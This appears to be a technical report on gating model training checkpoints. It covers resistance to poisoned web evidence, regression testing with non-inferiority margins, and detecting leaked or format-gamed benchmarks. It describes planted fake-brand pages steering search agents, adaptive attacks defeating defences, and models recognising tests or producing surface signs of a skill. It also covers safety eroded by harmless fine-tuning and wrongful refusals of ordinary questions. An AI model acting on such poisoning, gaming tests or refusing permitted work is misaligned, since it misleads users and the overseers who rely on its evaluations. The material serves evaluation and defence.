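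In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on shopping questions. They planted pages about fictional brands at three levels of sophistication: a bare claim, a claim worked into an ordinary guide or review, and a claim with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports. When a model saw the fake brand during a run, it recommended the brand 43%, 48% and 51% of the time at the three levels, respectively, averaged across the models.

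### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If making a model more robust always made it less accurate, a gate that required both might be impossible to pass. This concern comes from research on image classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case where the trade-off is unavoidable.

Suppose a classifier sorts items into two classes. It has one strong cue, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and 100 weak cues. Each weak cue is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.3 in the direction of the correct class. The average of all 100 weak cues has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it points to the correct class 99.9% of the time.

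Now suppose an attacker can shift every cue by 0.6. The weak cues then average 0.3 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that uses them is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong cue is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't reverse it, and a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most

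δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong cue. With p at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary items can score at most 19% under attack.

The following year, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced a training method called TRADES, which lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off. It splits the errors under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

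The boundary error is the share of items that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after a small change to the item. A weight in the training objective sets how heavily training penalizes this error. On a standard set of small images, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

The trade-off is unavoidable when the most useful cues are ones that an attacker can change and no other cues can replace them. The company would face it if each question came with a single document and forged documents looked exactly like honest ones. A model that accepted a share t of all documents would correctly answer a share t of the questions with honest documents and avoid a share 1 − t of the falsehoods, so the two scores would add up to 100%.

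With more evidence, a model can do well on both. The people in the *Synthetic Web* check scored 98% and 93%, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% and 91% when it had all the *DRNOISE* records. The company should therefore make sure its test questions include enough evidence to expose each forgery, or its gate could hold back every checkpoint.

Training on adversarial examples doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when the next sentence of a story injured a character. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data in three rounds, the second of which used a language model to paraphrase earlier examples. The total amount of training data stayed the same.

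On 100,033 new, ordinary story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the true rates could still differ severalfold. The rates for harmless excerpts are much more precise. The original classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of them and the final one 24.5%, so adversarial training did not make the classifier stricter with ordinary text. The new examples were real injuries that it should have caught anyway, so it could learn from them without giving up a useful cue.

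But both versions rejected about a quarter of harmless text. This hardly mattered in the experiment because the software could generate another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. The company's model can't replace a question with a different one, so it would fail the accuracy condition if it refused a quarter of honest questions.

Whether there is a loss can also depend on which ordinary skill the developer tests. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the same text. Six of the copies also received adversarial training, which altered the numbers that represent words inside the model. The most robust copy identified which of two names completes a sentence with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the copy without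 adversarial training. But on a test of whether the model predicts a later year after an earlier one, it scored 0.442, compared with 0.671, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the copies, this score fell as resistance to attack rose. A gate that tested only the first skill would have missed the loss on the second. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger models.

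The evidence on whether caution makes current language models less useful is mixed. Bi and colleagues repeated their tests with instructions that warned the models about planted evidence. The models then recommended the fake brand less often, about 29%, 36% and 39% of the time at the three levels. On searches without planted pages, a separate model rated the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 2. With the warning, the rating rose for four models, fell for five and did not change for one, while the average stayed at 1.42.

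On searches with planted pages, the warning reduced the usefulness rating for all ten models. Without the warning, every model's rating was higher with planted pages than without them. The model that gave the ratings had no information about which brands were fake, so it probably gave higher ratings for convincing recommendations of products that did not exist. Some of the fall with the warning may therefore reflect fewer such recommendations rather than a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Bi and colleagues advise against combining the two into one score, which also supports separate conditions in a gate.

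Extra doubt can reduce accuracy without making a model harder to deceive. Zhan and colleagues gave five models pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded. The models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording ("results suggest") and 6.8% of those with confident wording. The wording made little difference with false claims. The models date from 2024 and the samples were small. For two of the models, cautious wording raised the error rate on true claims by 20 points, but judging from the percentages, this was only about three claims out of 15. The company could check for the same problem by including honest documents that express uncertainty in its tests.

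### Why passing a fixed set of attacks can mislead

A checkpoint can resist all 50 attacks in a test and still be vulnerable. If attacks of this kind succeed 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 50 fail. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts against it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A larger test would give a better estimate of the 2% rate, but it wouldn't measure how often other kinds of attack succeed.

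Ziegler and colleagues' classifier shows how much a fixed set can miss. The final version was robust against examples that contractors had written to defeat earlier versions, but contractors who attacked it directly still found new examples that it missed. With software that suggested wording changes, finding one took 26 minutes on average, twice as long as for the original classifier. Without the software, it took 44 minutes, up from 20. The new examples also defeated the earlier versions almost as often, so the earlier tests had probably missed weaknesses that were there from the start.

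The time needed to find a new failure is a useful separate measure because it can keep rising after a model has reached a perfect score on every old attack. It also depends on who is searching. Members of the research team found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

A developer can also compare a weak attack with a strong one before accepting a model as robust. Elimadi did this with the copies of GPT-2 Small. The weak attack altered the model's input in a single step, and the strong one refined the alteration over ten steps. A copy qualified only if

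|L_strong − L_weak| ≤ 0.10

where L is the model's prediction error under each attack. If the strong attack does much more damage, resistance to the weak one is a poor guide to real robustness. Four of the six adversarially trained copies qualified. The other two had differences of 0.104 and 0.153, and the copy without adversarial training had a difference of 0.907.

A small difference between the two attacks' effects doesn't mean that a model is robust, since both could do severe damage. Elimadi therefore ranked the qualifying copies by a separate measure, the increase in error from ordinary text to the strong attack. Training used the same strong attack, so even the best result may not extend to other attacks.

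The company could apply the same check to forged documents, using one set of bare false statements and another of forgeries that support each other. In Bi and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brand 30% of the time after bare claims and 52% of the time after claims with apparent support. A gate based only on bare claims would have made the model look more resistant than it was.

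Attackers who adapt to a particular defence usually do better still. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues similarly tested 12 defences for language models. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Any robustness score is thus an upper estimate that depends on how hard the testers tried, so a developer should record the time, skill and number of attempts behind it.

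### A working definition of stability

These failures suggest a stricter adversarial condition than the two weekly scores in the company's original gate. For each kind of forged document k, let F_k(t) be the share of new questions that checkpoint t answers correctly on every one of m tries. Let W_k(t) be the share of similar but honest questions that it wrongly refuses or reports as conflicting. The checkpoint is stable if, for every k,

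F_k(t) ≥ φ, F_k(t − 1) ≥ φ, F_k(t − 1) − F_k(t) ≤ ε and W_k(t) ≤ ω

Here φ is the floor, ε is the largest fall the gate allows between checkpoints, and ω is the limit on wrongful refusals. The company might keep φ at 50% and ε at 5 points, ask each question three times, and set ω at 5%.

**A floor for the worst category.** Chen and colleagues' results show how much an average can conceal:

| Model | Recommended the planted brand, all attacks | Worst type of attack |
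|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 75.0% |

A rule that allowed an overall rate of 10% would pass the first three models. The most effective type of attack varies from model to model, so testing only the type that usually works best would not be enough. In Bi and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 did worst with bare claims, Qwen3.8-27B with claims inside ordinary guides, and Claude Opus 4.8 with claims that had apparent support. Some of these differences may be noise, since each rate seems to come from only about 60 runs.

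Noise also makes the worst category look worse than it is. If a checkpoint's true score is 58% in all three categories, the lowest measured score will average about 54% with 100 questions per category and about 56% with 500. The company needs to allow for this when it sets the floor.

**Repeated tries.** Suppose two checkpoints each average 60%. One always answers the same 60% of questions correctly, and the other has a 60% chance on every question. If each question is asked three times, the first checkpoint gets 60% of them right all three times, but the second only about 22%. The second is a much easier target, since a user or an attacker can ask again. Testing whether the model can handle a reworded question requires a separate check, because these repeats use the same words. If the company requires a correct answer on all three tries, it may have to lower its floor, since that score will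 usually be lower than the single-try score.

If two successive checkpoints must pass, checkpoint C in the original example would fail, because it scored 44% one week, below the floor, and 58% the next. Unlike *RL-ADA*'s rule, this one limits only falls in score. If an unready checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing each set of new questions, it has about a 0.25% chance of passing two in a row. A good checkpoint that passes 95% of the time will pass twice in a row about 90% of the time. But two successive checkpoints can easily share a weakness that neither test covers, so this requirement doesn't replace testing against a wider range of attacks.

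The adversarial test should include new questions, which would have exposed weaknesses in Ziegler and colleagues' classifier that old examples no longer revealed. At least some should come from people who have studied the latest checkpoint and are trying to make it fail. The score might then fall only because the questions are harder, so the company should also give them to the previous checkpoint.

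**A limit on wrongful refusals.** The accuracy condition already fails a model that refuses everything, but it can pass one that refuses only certain kinds of honest question, as Claude did with OpenClaw. Ten such refusals would lower the score on 1,000 questions by one point. The company should measure refusals on questions about honest documents that resemble each kind of forgery, such as a genuine correction to an official figure or a real warning that another source is unreliable. With 500 of these questions and a limit of 25 wrongful refusals, a checkpoint with a true refusal rate of 3% would pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 8% would fail about 99% of the time.

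## Comparisons before and after training: detecting and limiting regression

The third condition for moving to the next phase compares a checkpoint with the baseline on abilities that the current phase might not train. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, and each training step changes those weights to improve performance on the current task. If the training data contain no arithmetic, nothing corrects a change that makes the model worse at arithmetic. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

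The average score can rise while one ability gets worse. If a checkpoint gains 2 points on each of nine tests and loses 8 on a tenth, its average goes up by 1 point. The tests may also not cover the ability that got worse. *CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for forgetting, notes that most earlier studies covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use, mainly factual knowledge. The company's four older tests (arithmetic, programming, summarising and declining dangerous requests) do not cover following detailed instructions or holding a long conversation, for example.

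### Negative flips

A single test can hide losses in the same way. A negative flip is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The score shows only the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of questions

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net change in accuracy, even though one changes one answer in ten from right to wrong and the other changes three in ten.

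The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of questions or, in some studies, by the number that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of the old model's correct answers that were lost in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

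| Update | MMLU-Pro, change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro, correct answers lost | MATH, change in accuracy | MATH, correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 29.1% | +23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 28.3% | +1.8 points | 55.2% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 points | 27.4% | +19.6 points | 6.1% |
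| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 24.7% | +32.0 points | 17.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 lost 217 of its predecessor's 880 correct answers and gained about 640 others. On two programming tests, the five updates lost between 10% and 25% of the correct answers. These updates are complete new releases, so a single training phase would probably flip fewer answers.

Many of the flips may also be lucky guesses that later went wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many to expect. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, the share of all questions that flip from right to wrong by luck is

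(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

A model that scores 40% on four-option questions both times would flip 12% of the questions from right to wrong by guessing, without forgetting anything. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, guessing could explain about 60% of Gemma's negative flips by this formula, but only about 30% of those between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. Related models may guess alike, in which case it attributes too many flips to guessing.

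With this correction, Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after training. They found low to moderate forgetting in most of them, less than many earlier laboratory studies had reported. The largest losses were in knowledge and culture, and bigger models usually showed less forgetting.

Some of the lost answers were formatting errors rather than forgotten knowledge. A few models trained on programming problems answered with a number instead of the option's letter, or put the answer inside a piece of code, and the scoring software marked them wrong. This is a real regression in following instructions, but it needs a different remedy from lost knowledge. The scoring software can also have a large effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a mathematics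 test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The company should therefore score both checkpoints with the same software and read a sample of the lost answers.

Randomness in how the model samples words also causes flips. To account for this, *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asks each question ten times and compares the share of correct answers. A check that takes less compute is to run the baseline twice and count the flips between the two runs, which can only be due to chance.

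### A gain in one mode and a loss in another

Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model with a regression that was visible in only one way of using it. Verma had trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested it on the 30 questions from the two 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it seemed to gain 16.7 points, or five questions. But its average score fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, a loss of about seven questions, when it reasoned at length before answering.

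This model had gone through full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Verma also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and distillation, which trains the model to match a stronger model's word probabilities.

| Checkpoint | AIME score with reasoning | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.8% | 3.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning | 22.2% | 3.9 points |
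| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 46.7% | 2.7 points |
| Distillation | 47.5% | 7.4 points |

Verma attributes this to full fine-tuning changing the layers that convert words into numbers and back, which LoRA could not change. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the LoRA run also stored its weights at lower precision, and its checkpoint came from step 100 while the fully fine-tuned one came from step 200. A second full fine-tuning run, with 8-bit weights, lost 10.8 points, which makes it more likely that the type of update mattered. The main loss is far larger than the variation between runs, but every run used the same kind of short test, so the loss may differ in size on other mathematics problems.

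Scores on a short general-knowledge test and on a test of finding one fact in a long text both stayed at 100% in this series of experiments. A baseline comparison that used only those two tests would not have detected the damage to the model. The company should run its older tests in every mode that later phases or users will rely on.

### Why some training forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. They used the same questions for both methods and tried dozens of settings so that they could compare models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on older tests, but supervised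 fine-tuning lowered them substantially as it improved results on the new task, with the sharpest losses in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's:

D = average over new-task questions x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. A curve based on D alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models.

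In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so training mostly strengthens answers it already gave some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would almost never have given. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in the image experiment, where a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many patterns of answers were equally accurate. When the researchers chose the training labels closest to the original network's answers, the network forgot even less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. The distance from the original model therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

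*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but according to Sheng and Lu, it also found D to be a limited and inconsistent predictor. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both kinds of training in the publicly released models they examined, and Verma's damaged model was trained with reinforcement learning. Baseline tests are therefore still necessary when a developer uses reinforcement learning. D is still useful as an early warning during a phase, because a developer can measure it without running the older tests.

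Developers can also add examples of older tasks to the new training data. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on a broad mixture of subjects seemed to keep more of their abilities. Averaging the weights of the old and new models did not reliably help.

### Safety behaviour after harmless training

A model can lose safe behaviour even when its training data contain nothing harmful. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests whose answers were rated most harmful rose from about 6% to 32%. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from under 1% to 16%.

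These models are old, but in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found signs of a similar problem in newer ones. They used an AI system to flag suspicious examples in UltraChat, a widely used set of general conversations. In most cases, models trained without the flagged examples chose fewer misaligned answers, such as deceptive or flattering ones, on multiple-choice tests. An audit with open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit, so the effect's practical importance is uncertain.

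The company's first phase consists of harmless questions that the model should always answer, so the model may learn to answer everything. That could explain why checkpoint D in the original example declined fewer dangerous requests.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

If a checkpoint passes whenever its drop from the baseline is not statistically significant, a weaker test makes it easier to pass. Suppose training lowers a checkpoint's accuracy by 5 points, because it breaks 10% of the answers and fixes another 5%. A test at the standard 5% significance level would miss this loss more than half the time with 100 questions, and almost always with 20.

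Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower precision to save memory) was as good as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would be acceptable, so nobody could check them against a standard.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It comes from drug trials, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Let d be the checkpoint's true accuracy minus the baseline's, and let δ be the regression margin. The test starts by assuming an unacceptable loss:

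H₀: d ≤ −δ

H₁: d > −δ

The checkpoint passes only if the results are strong enough to reject H₀. The tester calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound for d and passes the checkpoint if the bound is above −δ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives this rule for comparing a new prediction model with a reference. Under this rule, a checkpoint that has lost δ or more passes at most about 5% of the time.

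Suppose the company gives the same 500 programming questions to the baseline and the checkpoint. The checkpoint loses 20 answers that the baseline got right and gains 15 that it got wrong. With b losses, c gains and n questions, the estimated change and its standard error are

d̂ = (c − b)/n = −5/500 = −1.0 point

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √34.95 / 500 = 1.18 points

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a general formula for SE, the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by √n, and the formula used here is the case where each answer is scored right or wrong. The lower bound is −1.0 − 1.645 × 1.18, or about −2.9 points, so the checkpoint passes with a 3-point margin but fails with a 2-point one. The drop is not significant in a sign test on the same results, since chance alone would produce at least 20 losses among 35 flips about 25% of the time.

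The bound depends on the number of flips as well as the net change. If the checkpoint had lost 120 answers and gained 115, the change would still be −1.0 point, but the lower bound would be −6.0. Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found that the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 pairs with exactly equal scores, the two models still differed in which questions they got right.

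Flips therefore determine how many questions the test needs. A formula that Singh uses to plan equivalence tests also fits this one-sided case:

n = ((1.645 + z) × √q / δ)²

Here q is the share of questions that flip, and z is 0.84 if an unchanged checkpoint should pass 80% of the time, or 1.645 if it should pass 95% of the time. With 7% flips, as in the example, the company would need:

| Margin | Questions for an 80% pass rate | Questions for a 95% pass rate |
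|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 480 | 840 |
| 2 points | 1,080 | 1,890 |
| 1 point | 4,330 | 7,580 |

These figures apply to a checkpoint whose overall accuracy has not changed. If its true accuracy has fallen by 1 point, the test needs four times as many questions for the checkpoint to pass a 2-point margin at the same rate.

The company's original rule allowed a measured drop of up to 2 points and did not account for noise. A checkpoint with a true loss of 2 points would pass one such test about half the time. If the company switched to the non-inferiority test but kept 500 questions, an unchanged checkpoint would pass each older test only about 52% of the time, and all four about 7% of the time if the results were independent. The stricter test is practical only with more questions or wider margins.

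Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't make two models equivalent, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) compared a small model with a larger, heavily compressed one on 542 programming tasks. The small model solved 48 tasks that the larger one did not, and the larger one solved 45 that the small one did not. The interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points worse to 3.5 points better for the small model. With a 3-point margin, the small model is non-inferior, but the two haven't been shown to be equivalent, since the small model might be more than 3 points better. Non-inferiority is enough when deciding whether to move a model to the next training phase, because an improvement is no reason to hold it back.

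Refusals of dangerous requests need a stricter measure than net change. If a checkpoint answers one dangerous request that the baseline declined and declines another that the baseline answered, the net change is zero, but the checkpoint has a new weakness, called a negative flip. The company can limit negative flips directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that did this when training a replacement model, by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. If the baseline declined 149 dangerous requests and the checkpoint still declines all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the checkpoint has lost fewer than 2% of such refusals. To show a loss below 1%, the company would need 299 requests and no failures.

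### Setting the margin from the cost of a loss

A developer has to set the margin, like the gate's other conditions, before seeing the results. Patodiya reports choosing the 3-point margin after seeing the data, and confirms that the conclusions would be the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points. That range is narrow, so a reader who thinks the limit should be 2 points can't rely on all of the conclusions.

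*Confidence Is Not a Promise* fixed its 2-point margin in advance, choosing the smallest difference its test could detect. This is convenient for planning, but does not establish whether a 2-point loss would matter.

The effect of a regression is fairly easy to estimate for a model with users. If people ask it 50,000 programming questions a month and the company would tolerate 500 extra failures, the margin is 500/50,000, or 1 point. A checkpoint between two training phases has no users yet, so a regression mainly means extra work to restore the ability before release. *Retaining by Doing* mentions evidence that a little retraining can revive some forgotten abilities. If a later phase will include arithmetic anyway, the company could reasonably allow a 3-point loss there. It has less reason to allow a loss in how the model handles dangerous requests, since a failure could do serious harm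 and the company may not know whether retraining has fully fixed the problem.

### Setting the margin from harmless training runs

Almost any training moves a model's scores a little. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured this drift to decide when a rise in misaligned behaviour was large enough to count. They fine-tuned each model separately on six harmless sets of questions and answers, about astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. For each kind of misbehaviour they then calculated

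τ = μ + Kσ

where μ is the average rise over the six runs, σ is its standard deviation, and K sets how cautious the rule is. To choose K, they split the six runs into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, set the limit from one group and counted how often the other group exceeded it. They kept the smallest K for which this happened no more than 5% of the time on average.

A rise counted only if it exceeded τ and was statistically significant. A significance test alone was too sensitive, because with 200 questions a rise of half a point could be significant but make no practical difference.

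Suppose six harmless training runs raise the rate at which a company's model answers dangerous requests by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 percentage points. The average increase is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 0.21. If K is 3, the company could set its regression margin at 0.4 + 3 × 0.21, or about 1 point.

Drift shows how much loss is normal, which may be more than is acceptable. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary instructions greatly increased harmful answers, and a margin based on such runs would accept the same damage every time. The company should therefore calculate one margin from normal drift and another from acceptable loss, and use the smaller. If the margin for acceptable loss is smaller, most checkpoints will fail the gate until the company changes its training method, for instance by adding examples of dangerous requests and refusals. If the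 margin for normal drift is smaller, a loss beyond it suggests that something unusual has happened, even if the loss would otherwise be acceptable.

The method requires six extra training runs for each model, which would take a lot of compute for a long phase. Shorter runs would use less, but they might produce less drift and so make the margin too strict.

### Different limits for different tests

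The sample release policy in NVIDIA's documentation combines many baseline comparisons into one decision. It sets limits of 1 point for critical tests and 1.5 points for supporting ones. Advisory tests appear in the report but never affect the decision.

A fixed limit in points suits a test with a high baseline better than one with a low baseline. A 1-point loss removes about one in 80 correct answers from a model that scores 80%, but one in ten from a model that scores 10%. The sample policy therefore adds a second limit for one difficult mathematics test. If the baseline is below 20%, the score may not fall by more than 2% of its baseline value. At a baseline of 10%, that is 0.2 points. On a test with fewer than 500 questions, 0.2 points is less than one question, so any net loss would block the release. The relative limit makes sense only on a large test or with many repeated runs.

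A missing result on a critical or supporting test prevents a pass, so a team can't get its model through by leaving out a test it would fail. The software reports insufficient evidence if a test has fewer than ten questions with results for both models, or no results for individual questions. The overall result is then inconclusive unless another test has failed.

Ten questions is a very low minimum. The software calculates a confidence interval, but according to NVIDIA, a test passes when the measured drop is within the limit. The checkpoint that lost 20 answers and gained 15 would pass even if the test were classed as critical, because its measured drop is exactly 1 point, although its true loss could easily be 2 points or more. The company could compare the lower bound, rather than the measured drop, with the limit, and keep the tiers, the relative limits and the rule about missing tests.

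### Losses that add up over several phases

Bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses, can also happen from one training phase to the next. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that developers should measure forgetting over the whole series of training stages, because each round can erode what earlier rounds established. Suppose the company's later phases each cost the model 1.5 points on summarising, and the margin is 2 points from one phase to the next:

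| Checkpoint | True score | Change from last phase | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | | |
| After phase 1 | 78.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| After phase 2 | 77.0% | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
| After phase 3 | 75.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |

Every phase stays within the 2-point margin. If the company allowed a total drop of 4 points from the original model, it would stop after phase 3. Comparing only with the last successful checkpoint, as HORIZON does, would let the decline continue.

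Comparing only with the original model has the opposite weakness. If summarising rises from 80% to 90% in one phase and falls to 79% in the next, the checkpoint is just 1 point below the original but 11 points below the previous checkpoint. Feng and colleagues studied two approval policies for updates to medical software, one that compared each update with the first approved version and another that compared it with the latest. Neither policy on its own guaranteed a limit on bad approvals.

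The company should therefore require both:

L(new − original) > −Δ and L(new − last) > −δ

where L is the lower 95% bound for the change, Δ is the total loss allowed over all phases, and δ is the loss allowed in one phase. Feng and colleagues also defined an acceptable update as one that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, which keeps developers from spending the allowance on changes that bring no benefit. In a training gate, the accuracy condition can do the same if the new phase has to produce a real gain.

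The group of older tests also has to grow. The company's first phase teaches the model to answer from honest documents, and training on forgeries in the second phase could damage that ability. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* separately tracks the questions that a model learned to answer in one stage, to check whether it still answers them correctly after the next. The company could do the same with the honest-document questions that the original assistant got wrong and the first phase fixed. It should choose these questions with one set of runs and measure retention on another, because some of the apparent gains will be lucky answers.

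For these comparisons, the company needs to keep the original model and the last passing checkpoint, not just their scores. It can then rerun all three models under the same conditions when it replaces old test questions or changes the scoring software.

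## Tests of whether a passing model has learned the skill or only the test

A checkpoint can meet all three conditions of the gate without having the skill they are meant to measure. Suppose one of the company's checkpoints answers 88% of the honest-document questions correctly, scores 60% on forged documents and has lost nothing from the baseline. It might still do badly with real users' documents, for any of four reasons:

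- The test questions leaked into its training data, and it memorised the answers.
- It trained on questions in the test's format and learned the format. If the forged document always comes last, for example, it can simply ignore the last document.
- Training rewarded a visible sign of the skill, such as the sentence "the sources disagree", and it now writes the sentence without comparing the sources.
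- It recognises the test and behaves differently in ordinary use.

More questions of the same kind would share the fault, so neither a larger test nor a higher threshold solves the problem.

### Leaked questions

Questions leak when developers collect training text from websites that reproduce them, or when someone reads the test and then writes similar training examples. A modest leak can change the result for a model close to the pass threshold. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 85% answers 425 of 500 questions correctly on average, 14 short of the threshold of 439. If it has memorised 93 of the questions, it gains about 14 that it would otherwise have missed, and its expected score reaches the threshold.

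A tester can detect leaked test questions by writing new ones by the same method and comparing the scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the originals, and the drop tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

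Mistakes in the answer key can also reveal a leak. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 problems correctly would therefore score only about 84%, and a score of 95% would suggest it had learned the answer key. The company could also plant 20 questions with arbitrary wrong answers in the key and leave them out of the score. A checkpoint that gives several of those answers was almost certainly trained on the test.

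### Learning the test's format

A tester can check for this by testing the same skill in a different format, for example by reordering the documents, renaming the agencies in them, or asking for an explanation where the original asked for a date. If a checkpoint scores 95% on the original questions and 70% on the variants, its skill probably depends on the format, or it has memorised the originals. With 500 questions of each kind and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.3 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 5 points.

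*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to tasks that most people can do in about a minute, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that keep the logic of the task but change details such as names, word order or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

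The strictest score requires 16 correct answers in a row, from four tries at each of the four versions. The researchers estimate it from the six tries. If a model is right c times out of six on one version, the estimated chance that four tries would all be right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. One wrong answer in six reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the family.

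| Model | Single try | Same question, four tries | Four versions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

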